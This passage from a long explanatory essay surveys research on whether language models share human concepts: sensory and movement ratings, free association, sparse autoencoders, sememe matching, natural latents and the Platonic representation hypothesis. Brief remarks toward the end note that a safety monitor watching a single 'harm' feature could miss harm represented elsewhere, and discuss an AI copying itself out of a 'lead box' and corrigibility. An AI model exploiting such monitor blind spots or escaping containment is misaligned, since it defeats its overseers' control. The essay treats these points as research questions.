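It is easier for a model to agree with people as well as they agree with one another than to reach the human ceiling. GPT-4's ratings for vision, touch and hand movements were closer to individual people's ratings than people's were to one another. This is probably because GPT-4's ratings resembled an average, while each person's ratings include their own quirks.

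Xu and colleagues also used RSA, which compares whole tables of distances. For the two GPT models, the match with people was only about 0.02 lower on the senses than on the non-sensory scales, but about 0.21 lower on movements. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both. To explain the weaker match on movements, they suggest that people may rarely write about how they move, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body.

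GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. If images help, GPT-4 and Gemini should have the largest advantage on scales closely related to vision, such as how easy a thing is to imagine, and the smallest on scales such as taste. The results matched this prediction. A scale's link to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM. However, the models in each pair differed in much more than their access to images, and Gemini still fell short of people on all six senses.

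### Newer models

These four models are now old. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 newer ones, which rated 751 English nouns on 14 scales, from colour and taste to morality and time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. The averages for different kinds of scale varied a lot:

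| Model | Senses | Movement | Feelings and thoughts | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The sensory weakness has largely disappeared in large models. Scores also rise with size within model families. Llama 3.1 scored −0.16 on the senses with 8 billion parameters and 0.73 with 70 billion. Training on images doesn't seem to be necessary. Qwen3 8B, which takes only text, scored 0.81 on the senses, while the version that also takes images scored 0.30. The two may differ in other parts of their training, so this doesn't show that images do harm, but it weakens the earlier evidence that models need images to rate sensory content.

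Some models still score low on movement, and greater size doesn't fix this. Google's small Gemma 3 12B scored 0.69, while its far more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12. The more capable model seems unlikely to know less about movement. Because there was only one movement scale, and the models may have interpreted the question differently, these low scores are weaker evidence of missing knowledge than Xu and colleagues' results for five separate body parts.

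### What comes to mind first

Because a rating question names the quality to consider, Chlapanis and colleagues also tested which qualities models mention unprompted. They had models repeat an experiment in which people listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "sympathy", someone might write "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". Coders sort each answer into one of four categories: something you can sense or do (hug), a social situation (friends), a feeling or other inner state (joy), or a verbal association (sun).

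| | Feelings and inner states | Verbal associations | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (ceiling) |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.9% | 39.6% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The last column measures whether the model uses each category for the same words as people do. If $h_{wc}$ is the share of people's answers to word $w$ that fall into category $c$, and $m_{wc}$ is the model's share, the score is

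$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{c} \operatorname{corr}_w\left(h_{wc},\, m_{wc}\right)$$

A model could mention feelings as often as people do and still get a low score by mentioning them for the wrong words. Llama 3.1 70B scored highest, at just under 0.38. Larger and more capable models did no better than small ones, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

A second experiment, which used different categories and asked for five clues that would help a partner guess a word, gave similar results. On 235 abstract words, the best model scored 0.37, against a ceiling of 0.92. On concrete words, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53. The researchers conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. This seems too strong, because the ceiling for concrete words is also 0.92, so the gap there is smaller but still large.

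The same models do well when they rate feelings and sensations and badly when they have to come up with them unprompted. The gap remains when the words are the same. On the 93 nouns used in both the rating and the listing experiment, counting only the three kinds of content the experiments share, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover this content when a question names it but don't draw on it as people do when they answer freely.

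They also tested some less interesting explanations:

- **Too few answers.** Feelings might simply come later in a model's list. Asking for 12 properties instead of four raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.27 to 0.35 but made little difference to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- **The wording.** A chatbot may try to give a correct and complete answer when people just write whatever occurs to them. Asking for the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.34. Asking the models to recall personal experiences lowered all three scores.
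- **A single respondent.** The human answers came from ten people per word, and a model is more like one person answering ten times. Pooling the answers of all 21 models gave 0.39.

The coding is a more serious worry. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sorted the models' answers into categories, and it agreed with the researchers' labels on 67% of them. The categories are hard to apply, and two of the researchers, working separately, agreed on only 69%. When the researchers replaced Flash-Lite's labels with their own for three models, the scores changed by only about 0.01 on average, so Flash-Lite seems to be about as good a coder as they are. But other people had coded the human answers years earlier, and the ceiling of 0.97 measures how consistent the answers were under that coding. It doesn't account for a new coder drawing the boundaries differently, so the real ceiling is probably lower. Some of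 the resemblance among the models could also come from using the same coder for all of them.

The choice of coder is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Changing coders shifted each category's overall share by about two percentage points, while people mentioned feelings and inner states more than twice as often as the three leading models did.

### Does post-training make it worse?

Chlapanis and colleagues also checked whether post-training, which includes instruction tuning, contributes to the gap. They compared two small models with their base versions, which had only learned to predict text:

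| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The base versions' answers were closer to people's and mentioned feelings more often. They still produced far too many verbal associations, so the problem doesn't start with post-training. The comparison is a little unfair, because base models need several worked examples to do the task, and the choice of examples shifted their answers more than it shifted those of the tuned models.

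Studdiford and colleagues had found the opposite for similarity judgments, where instruction tuning was the best predictor of a human-like arrangement of objects. The two results could both be right if tuning helps a model answer a precise question about which two things are alike, but also makes it write more like a reference book when the question is open. In that case there is no general answer to whether post-training makes concepts more human-like.

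### Taking a network apart

What a model says depends on how it interprets the question, so researchers also search for primitives in its internal states. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small extra network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers call the items features. If $x$ is the vector, the autoencoder calculates

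$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

Each number in $z$ is the strength of one feature, and $\sigma$ sets the weak ones to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions that the features stand for, and $\hat{x}$ is the attempt to rebuild the original vector from them. Many autoencoders are trained to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

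The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises using many features or activating them strongly. The list of features can be much longer than the vector. For example, vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers, and one autoencoder for the model has about 147,000 features.

A small example shows how an autoencoder splits a vector into features, and how it can miss primitives. Suppose vectors have two numbers and there are three features: "metal" in the direction (1, 0), "round" in the direction (0, 1) and "coin" in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The network represents a coin as (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild this exactly as 3 parts metal and 4 parts round, or as 5 parts coin. The penalty is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so training favours the second, in which only "coin" is active. Someone looking for sensory primitives would conclude that the network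 doesn't represent coins as metal or round, although the vector contains both facts.

Chlapanis and colleagues used autoencoders to look for the missing feelings and sensations in two small models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B. For each of 425 nouns, they wrote ten simple, riddle-like sentences that ended just before the noun. This gave them a pool of features that respond when the model is about to produce a sensory, emotional or social word. They then checked how well each feature tracked human ratings of the 751 nouns.

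For most scales, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. Picking the best of thousands of features inflates these correlations, but with 751 words, chance alone should rarely produce one above about 0.2. When asked directly for sensory ratings, Gemma 3 4B gave answers that were almost uncorrelated with people's, yet one of its features had a correlation of 0.58 with the human ratings. The model therefore contained some sensory information that its answers didn't reflect.

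These features are not clean primitives, though. The sensory one responds mainly to food. Of the movement features that the researchers could inspect on a public website, the best one responds to forceful or momentous events. The one for time responds to advantages and setbacks. Artificially turning up the social feature increased the share of social answers by 15 percentage points, and turning up the feature for inner states increased the share of inner-state answers by 9 points. This confirms that the features influence what the model writes, but it doesn't make the model's normal answers any more human-like.

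### Atoms and sememes

A more direct test is to start from a list of proposed primitives and look for each one in the network. One such list comes from HowNet, a hand-made Chinese and English dictionary that describes words with about 2,500 basic units of meaning called sememes. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared these sememes with the units inside three language models.

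They first had to decide what counts as a basic unit of a network. In the coin example, the same vector had two descriptions, so asking which features it "really" contains has no answer. Hu and colleagues prove that there is only one description if the features are different enough from one another. If no vector uses more than $K$ features, it is enough that the similarity $\mu$ of any two features satisfies

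$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K - 1}$$

With two features at a time, the similarity must stay below 1/3. "Coin" and "round" have a cosine of 0.8, far above this limit. The researchers use an adjusted cosine because stretching a network's internal space can change ordinary angles without changing what the network does. They call units "representational atoms" if they meet the similarity condition and the original vectors can be rebuilt from them.

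Existing autoencoders often lost information or had features that were too similar. A new version with separate thresholds for positive and negative values lost less information and had more distinct features in all eight combinations of model and data tested. Units that were easier to tell apart also tended to have a more consistent meaning, with a correlation of 0.71.

To compare atoms with sememes, the researchers treated both as sets of words. A sememe is the set of words that HowNet describes with it, and an atom is the set of words that switch it on. They scored the overlap with

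$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the atom's words that belong to the sememe and $R$ is the share of the sememe's words that the atom covers. Suppose a sememe for fruit covers ten words, and an atom responds to four of them and to one vegetable. Then $P$ is 0.8, $R$ is 0.4 and $F_1$ is 0.53. Adding a second atom that responds to five other fruits raises both $P$ and $R$ to 0.9, so $F_1$ is 0.9 too.

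Hu and colleagues found that a single atom matched only about 1% of the 2,135 sememes they tested. Most sememes needed a combination of more than six atoms from different layers of the network, and sememes that covered more words needed more atoms. These combinations matched the sememes far better than the best single atoms did. Hu and colleagues conclude that the atoms are finer pieces of meaning, from which the network builds something like human concepts.

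The first half of this result is more convincing than the second. In the smallest of the three models, the search could choose from up to 3.8 million atoms across 26 layers. If the network had a unit for each sememe, a search that large should have found it. But having so many atoms to choose from also makes it easier to match almost any set of words with a small group of atoms. Combinations spread over more layers didn't score higher, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out. Building the combinations on half of a sememe's words and testing them on the other half would be more informative.

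The figure of "more than six" units per concept depends on the tool as well as the network. *AlignSAE* (2025) reports that ordinary autoencoders spread each of its test concepts over hundreds or thousands of features. Autoencoders with more features tend to split concepts further. HowNet's sememes are one team's choice of basic units, so a network without them isn't necessarily missing anything that people have.

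### Mapping human concepts into a network and back

Even if no unit matches a human concept exactly, the units might preserve how narrower concepts nest inside broader ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* with 36 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. They arranged the features in a lattice, a diagram in which each set sits below the sets that contain it. Then they looked for where 1,628 human concepts fit in the lattice.

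All but 16 of these concepts are about spelling, such as words that start with "s" or with "st". The rest are short word lists, such as weekdays and months. These concepts are very different from "harm", but spelling has the advantage that nobody can dispute which words belong to each concept, or that every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s".

For each concept, the researchers found the smallest feature that responds to at least 70% of its members. If the network organised its features as people organise the concepts, the feature for a narrower concept, such as "st", would lie inside the feature for the broader one, "s". This was the case in only 0.8% of 58,104 tests. In 39%, the two concepts shared one feature, so the distinction was lost. In another 29%, the concepts had separate features, but the narrower concept's feature didn't lie inside the broader one's.

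Many of these failures occur because the features represent something slightly different from the human concepts. The feature for "b" also responds to "getBean" and "listBox", so it means roughly "b near the start". Words beginning with "tw" therefore fall under both "t" and "w", and are grouped under "w" because its feature is smaller. Lists of words grouped by meaning had similar problems. Weekdays and months have their own features, but in 60% of cases the feature for such a list lay outside the feature for its broader group, such as time, compared with 13% for random sets of the same size.

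Starting with the model's features rather than human concepts worked better. The researchers took a feature, found the smallest other feature that contained it, and had a language model describe both. When the larger feature was fairly specific, it represented a broader category that included the smaller one in 70% of cases. For example, features for Reuters and CNN were contained in a feature for news media. The autoencoder's training did not specify this hierarchy.

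The 0.8% and 70% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers every nested pair of human concepts, while the second comes from 40 pairs in which the larger feature responded to less than 1% of all words. Most features that lie inside another lie inside a very broad one, and for those the figure was 3% rather than 70%. These results suggest that some parts of the network's own hierarchy make sense to people, but that there is little chance of finding a given human hierarchy in it.

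Pairs of features sometimes had a combined meaning that neither feature had alone. One feature responded to ancient people and places, such as Hadrian and Pompeii, and another to words for outdated things, such as "archaic" and "vintage". Words that activated both features were about ancient times, such as "fossil" and "antiquity". A short rule could describe the overlap well in 31% of the 120 pairs. This is compatible with the idea that networks build concepts from simpler parts, although these parts differ from the ones a psychologist would list.

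In a side result of the study, a simple classifier could read a word's first letter from the network's internal state with 96% accuracy, but only 5% of the searches for a letter's feature found a close match. So a network's internal state can encode a concept almost perfectly without any single feature for it, and a failed search for a feature is poor evidence that the concept is missing.

### Do single neurons carry single concepts?

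Two publications from late 2026 challenge the idea that a network's own neurons mix unrelated concepts, which was why researchers turned to autoencoders. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity count separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Anthropic researchers, reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

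Hu and colleagues seem to disagree. They argue that a unit can't have one clear meaning unless it passes their test of whether units can be told apart, and neurons did badly on it. But passing the test requires a vector to have a unique description, which is very hard to achieve when many neurons are active at the same time. A neuron could fail the test and still respond to only one kind of thing.

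Zhang and colleagues offer a way to reconcile some of the findings. Whether a unit seems to mix concepts depends on which concepts we have words for. A unit for "b near the start" follows a single rule, but it looks like a mixture to someone looking for first letters.

Even if Cammarata is right that every neuron has one meaning, there may not be a neuron for every human concept. Each worker in a car factory may have exactly one task without any of them having the task "build the car". Similarly, a model may use many neurons to represent one concept, even if each neuron has only one meaning. Hu and colleagues' result about sememes involves many neurons per concept.

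### Missing, or present but unused?

This evidence could mean that models lack the primitives of human concepts because they have no senses or bodies. It could also mean that models have the primitives, but spread over many units, and don't use them as people do.

The second reading has more evidence behind it, at least for information about the senses. Large models now rate sensory content well, and even much simpler systems contain a good deal of it. Chen and colleagues predicted their Mandarin ratings from word vectors learned only from text, and the predictions had an average correlation of 0.62 with the real ratings. Gupta and colleagues made similar predictions for 34,110 English words and phrases. Their network's average squared error was 0.016, compared with 0.028 for always guessing the average rating, so it accounted for roughly 43% of the variance in the ratings.

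The two studies had different results for which senses are easiest to recover. Chen and colleagues got better results for sight and hearing than for taste and smell, while Gupta and colleagues had their smallest errors on taste and smell. The difference may come from how they measured success. Most words have almost nothing to do with taste, so a system that always predicts a taste rating near zero makes small errors even if it has learned little about taste.

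Gupta and colleagues' system also predicted which invented words would remind people of a particular sense or body part, such as "crilollering" for hearing. The choices of 281 students correlated significantly with its predictions on 6 of the 11 scales, including hearing and interoception but not smell or touch. Some sensory associations therefore seem to come from a word's spelling or sound.

However, these predictions came from programs that had learned from thousands of human ratings how to combine the numbers in a vector. The predictions show that the vector contains the information, but not that a model combines the numbers in the same way when it uses the word. If it doesn't, some extra training on sensory ratings might be enough to make it do so.

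The case for missing primitives is strongest for movement, where scores are low and larger models aren't reliably better. Models may also lack something that none of these tests can detect. For example, Xu and colleagues' instructions for one scale asked how exciting "human beings" find each word. A model can answer correctly from what people say about their experience, much as people blind from birth can know about colours.

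The difference between the information a model has about a concept and the information it uses may matter more for safety. A model that can rate how strongly "consent" involves feelings, but lists contracts and signatures first, might miss somebody's distress unless a question asks about it. This is a guess, because listing associations is a different task from judging a case. A model might list no feelings and still detect that the person in a story is frightened.

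Some safety methods try to detect or change a concept inside a model by acting on one direction or feature. Hu and colleagues point out that, because concepts are spread out, this may reach only part of the concept or disturb others that share the same units. For example, a monitor that tracks a single feature for "harm" could catch every obvious example but miss the kinds of harm that the network represents elsewhere.

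## Would any capable learner arrive at human concepts?

Most of the systems researchers have compared with people learned from text, pictures and labels that people had made, so we should expect some resemblance. It would be more reassuring if any capable learner in our world ended up with roughly our concepts, even one that had never read human writing. This hope has two main versions. The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that the structure of the world makes some summaries far more useful than others, so very different minds will tend to find the same ones. The Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent things more and more alike as they become more capable.

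### Summaries that different learners can share

A tree contains more detail than anyone could keep track of. But if you know that it is a healthy young oak, you can predict a lot about any of its branches, and you can often tell that it is one from a single branch. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, describe this kind of summary mathematically. A latent is something that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a bent coin.

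Imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. As Quine pointed out, they could still explain what they see in completely different ways. Alice wants a guarantee that someone who knew Bob's latent could work out hers, whichever latent Bob uses to explain the connection between the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent $\Lambda$ meets two conditions:

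1. Mediation: if you know the latent, one part tells you nothing more about the other, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
2. Redundancy: you can work out the latent from either part alone, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Suppose you toss a bent coin 2,000 times and treat the first 1,000 tosses as one part and the last 1,000 as the other. If you don't know the coin's bias, many heads in the first part should make you expect many in the second. Once you know the bias, you learn nothing new about the second part from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation. It also comes close to satisfying redundancy, because the share of heads in either part will usually be within about three percentage points of the true bias. The parts have to be fairly large, because a single toss would not be enough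 to estimate the bias. The temperature of a gas works in the same way. You can measure it in any reasonably large region, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the exact motions of the molecules in one region from those in a distant one.

Other facts about the coin meet only one of the conditions. You can usually tell from either batch whether most tosses came up heads. But that fact doesn't satisfy mediation, because "mostly heads" leaves open whether the coin lands heads 55% or 95% of the time, and the first batch would help you tell which. The complete list of results from the first batch satisfies mediation trivially, but you can't work it out from the second batch.

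The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly. Given the value of Bob's latent, the two parts are independent, so anything calculated from $X_1$ is independent of anything calculated from $X_2$. Alice's latent can be calculated from either part, with the same answer. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Bob's latent must determine Alice's. The conditions are also necessary. Bob might use all of $X_1$ as his latent, or all of $X_2$, and his latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's in both cases only if hers can be calculated from each part.

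The result still holds with small errors. Assuming every bias is equally likely beforehand, Wentworth and Lorell calculate how well the coin's bias determines whether most of the first 1,000 tosses came up heads. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about this, where a fair toss has an uncertainty of one bit. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

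This guarantees translation, but not that Bob has the same concept. If Bob has memorised every toss, he has enough information to estimate the bias, but he may never have thought to do it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that learners with limited capacity will often use natural latents anyway, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation. That seems plausible, but they don't prove it.

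The theorem also doesn't establish which human concepts are natural latents. Some sets of observations have none, even approximately. Temperature is a good candidate because it can be measured in any region of the gas. But whether a patient consented to an operation may depend on one conversation that left no trace in the operating theatre. The general concept of consent might still be a natural latent across many cases, but nobody has shown this for "consent", "harm" or "leave".

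### Do networks converge as they grow?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Pictures and sentences are like different shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner might work out what that world is like from either.

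To compare two networks, they check whether the same items are close together in both. If $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items nearest to item $i$ in network A, and $N_k^B(i)$ is the same for network B, the score over $n$ items is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks well also represented photographs in more similar ways. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, giving the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16, which means that the two networks shared fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours on average. Chance would give about 0.01, so there is clearly some agreement, but the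 paper leaves open whether to call it strong.

They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Some networks learn by telling apart things that occur together from things that don't. In the ideal case, the dot product of two of their vectors is, up to a constant,

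$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

which is positive if $a$ and $b$ occur together more often than chance. If sand and sea appear together in pictures exactly as often as in descriptions, both networks end up with the same table of similarities. Real pictures and descriptions don't correspond this neatly. Huh and colleagues themselves point out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

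Most of this evidence compares networks with one another. The exception is colour, where statistics from either text or images gave an arrangement similar to the one people perceive. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts more broadly that if brains share the ideal representation, whatever pushes models towards it should also make them more like brains. The comparisons with human judgments give this only limited support, since network size alone made little difference to how closely networks matched people.

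### Is the convergence real?

Part of the trend came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that measures such as CKA tend to give larger networks higher similarity scores even if the networks have nothing in common. One reason is that larger networks usually have longer vectors, which look more similar by chance when there are few items. The other is that researchers often report the best match between any two layers, and larger networks have more layers to choose from.

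Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and then calculate the best score again. After many shuffles, they find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.14. After this correction, the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability, across 204 pairs of language and vision models, fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they represent as close together, but not in the distances between those things.

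*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues in reply that the agreement extends beyond neighbours. For each network, the study found the set of links that connects all 1,024 items with the smallest total length. Which items were linked also matched better in more capable models. When the lengths of the links had to match closely as well, only about 6% of the score remained and the trend flattened. This supports the conclusion about distances. The matching links are weaker evidence of agreement on the overall arrangement, because the shortest set always links every item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of the links are the local ones that earlier studies had already measured.

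A more serious problem is that 1,024 pictures are very few. If a collection contains only one other car, that car will be the nearest neighbour of a car in both networks. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model, but a caption about the same make in the language model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the measure alone doesn't explain the drop.

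Finding the ten nearest items among 15 million is a much stricter test than finding ten among a thousand. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead, the score between vision and language models hardly changed. The networks therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions helped, but there was little further improvement beyond 100 to 250 words. The newest language models also matched vision models less well than the original trend predicted from their reasoning test results.

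These results are a problem for the claim that all networks are converging on one representation. They are less of a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because Wentworth doesn't claim that two learners will agree on which of a million cars is most similar to a given car.

### Translation without a dictionary

Researchers have also translated between networks by matching them without labels, starting with languages. According to *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), word vectors learned separately in different languages are related by a rotation that researchers can find without any translated words.

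*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) does something similar for whole passages with a program called vec2vec, which translates between models that turn text into vectors. In one test, the translated vectors had an average cosine of 0.80 with the correct ones. In batches of 8,192 passages, the correct passage was the nearest match 99% of the time. An older method reached a cosine of 0.70 but almost never found the right passage, so a fairly high cosine does not guarantee accurate matching. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* reports that other pairs of models had cosines as high as about 0.92.

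Both models in each pair had learned from human text, and the researchers tested vec2vec on the same kind of text it had trained on. The result shows that different models extract much the same structure from human writing, but not whether a system that had never seen our writing would have it too.

Matching text to pictures is harder. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes a method that could sometimes match ten categories of pictures to their names perfectly without being given any pairs. A more practical version classified 51.1% of pictures correctly in a standard set with ten categories, where guessing gets 10%. This is impressive, but the differences between ten very distinct categories are the sort of broad structure that Koepke and colleagues would expect pictures and text to share.

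### A shared world or shared human data?

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that representations learned from text, pictures, sound and brain activity share a structure, but denies that this structure must reveal reality at its most fundamental level. Dragons are a counterexample. Networks place the word "dragon" close to "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and place pictures of dragons similarly close to pictures of serpents and monsters. Since dragons don't exist, the networks must have learned this from people who tell similar stories and paint similar pictures.

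Photographs also reflect human influence, though less obviously. Cameras record roughly the wavelengths that people can see, usually from about the height of a human eye, and image files leave out details that people wouldn't notice. Sound recordings are similarly designed for human ears. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often want AI systems to resemble people, so they may keep the designs that do and abandon others. Two networks could therefore agree because of the world they both learned about or because of the human influence on their data and design.

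The theorem in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* helps separate these explanations. It concerns networks that learn from pairs of related observations, such as two views of one scene. If two kinds of data show the same world, and the training pairs connect the same states of that world, networks trained separately on each kind learn the same representation up to a rotation. In practice, a network trained on well-chosen pairs needed 21.6 million samples to reach a level of agreement that ordinary next-word prediction reached with 900 million.

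The theorem doesn't require people to have made the data, so in principle a robot and a person could arrive at the same concepts by living in the same world. But they would also have to treat the same experiences as related. For most current AI systems, people determine what counts as related, either by selecting the pairs or by writing the text. A robot that learned from its own rewards might relate experiences differently.

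*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related problem. Suppose an internal state becomes active for every dog and also for foxes at dusk. It could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "dog or fox at dusk" and always be right. Better similarity scores between networks can't settle this, since two networks could share the state either way. The paper suggests looking at the task for which a system uses the representation. If a system uses the state to decide when to put out dog food, for instance, its response to foxes looks like a mistake.

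### Concepts as tools for a task

Sotala originally suggested that there might be one best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task. He later put much more weight on the task. Two people in the same place will form different concepts if they have different jobs, or even different tools. His best example is traditional navigation in the Pacific. Navigators there pictured a third island to one side of their route and tracked its position against the stars as they sailed. Some anthropologists thought this island was a refuge in case of trouble, but it was sometimes imaginary. The navigators found Western charts just as puzzling. Pacific and Western navigators were all human and sailed between real islands under the same sky, but they used different concepts to find their way.

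Sotala explains this through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The value of a situation $s$ includes the rewards that it can lead to later:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, V(s') \,\right]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose opening a door earns 10 points, and you can reach it either by picking up a key or by climbing a rope, neither of which earns points itself. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and each takes one step, standing beside the key and standing below the rope are both worth 9. A learner rewarded only for opening the door could treat them as the same kind of situation because their values are equal, even though a key looks nothing like a rope.

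DeepMind's Space Invaders player grouped game states in much this way. However, the researchers examined the network's last internal layer, which it uses to calculate the value of each move, so that layer was bound to reflect value. Earlier layers might have grouped states more by appearance. Sotala also acknowledges that people learn much about their surroundings without any particular reward, partly out of curiosity.

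Wentworth agrees that values affect which concepts a mind uses. An alien that didn't care about anything on the Earth's surface would probably have no concept of a tree, just like an alien that had never seen the Earth. But he thinks values only select from a roughly discrete set of concepts that the world makes available. A mind may have or lack the concept "tree", but it won't have a natural concept that is almost "tree".

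One critic compared concepts to the colours you might choose if you could use only 100 to reproduce a photograph. The best choice changes slightly with the photograph, the program and the way you measure errors, so we might expect concepts to vary continuously too. Wentworth replied that these differences are small. If points form six clear clusters, programs may draw the edges slightly differently or merge the clusters into two or three larger groups, but they won't produce every arrangement in between.

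This is a good reply about typical trees and boxes, but it doesn't settle borderline cases, such as an AI that copies itself out of the lead box. The Pacific navigators also show that two groups can each have a good set of concepts for the same situation and still find it very hard to understand each other, even if both sets were always available.

### How alien could an AI's concepts be?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in 2022 that an AI's thoughts would be alien "on a staggering scale". In a 2024 exchange with Wentworth, he said he wouldn't be surprised if a powerful AI had recognisable thoughts about electrons, because electrons are part of the world that anyone has to predict. He expected less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and much less in concepts that depend on the mind that uses them.

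His example was "easy to understand". An AI might have nothing like human effort, so it might classify problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky thinks that human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, both depend heavily on our own minds in this way. The rule about the lead box has the same problem, because whether an AI leaves when it copies itself depends on what counts as "itself". An AI that can run in many places at once has little reason to draw that line where a person would.

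Others in the discussion replied that an AI can need a concept without sharing it. People's goals help explain what they do, so a system that predicts people well should represent those goals, even if it has no similar goals itself. Similarly, a teacher who knows the right answer to a problem can better predict students' mistakes. An AI without access to human concepts also couldn't learn from human science and would have to rediscover it through slow experiments.

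This is a strong argument that a capable AI could work out what people mean by "harm", but a weaker one that the AI would use that concept in its own planning. Present models partly fit Yudkowsky's ranking. They do well on kinds of objects and less well on emotion and animacy, and when they list what abstract words bring to mind, their answers are more like one another's than like people's. But these models learned mainly from human data, so we can't tell from these results how much of the overlap would remain without it.

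### Systems that learn from their own experience

Wentworth and Huh and colleagues would expect different things of a warehouse robot that learned only from its own cameras and rewards, without any human text. If Wentworth is right, the robot should have something very close to our concepts of a box, a shelf and a person, if these help it predict what will happen. It might lack "birthday", because nothing it needs to predict depends on birthdays. Huh and colleagues would expect more overlap with human concepts as the robot takes on more varied tasks, but they allow that a single-purpose robot might do better with shortcuts that have little to do with how the rest of the world works.

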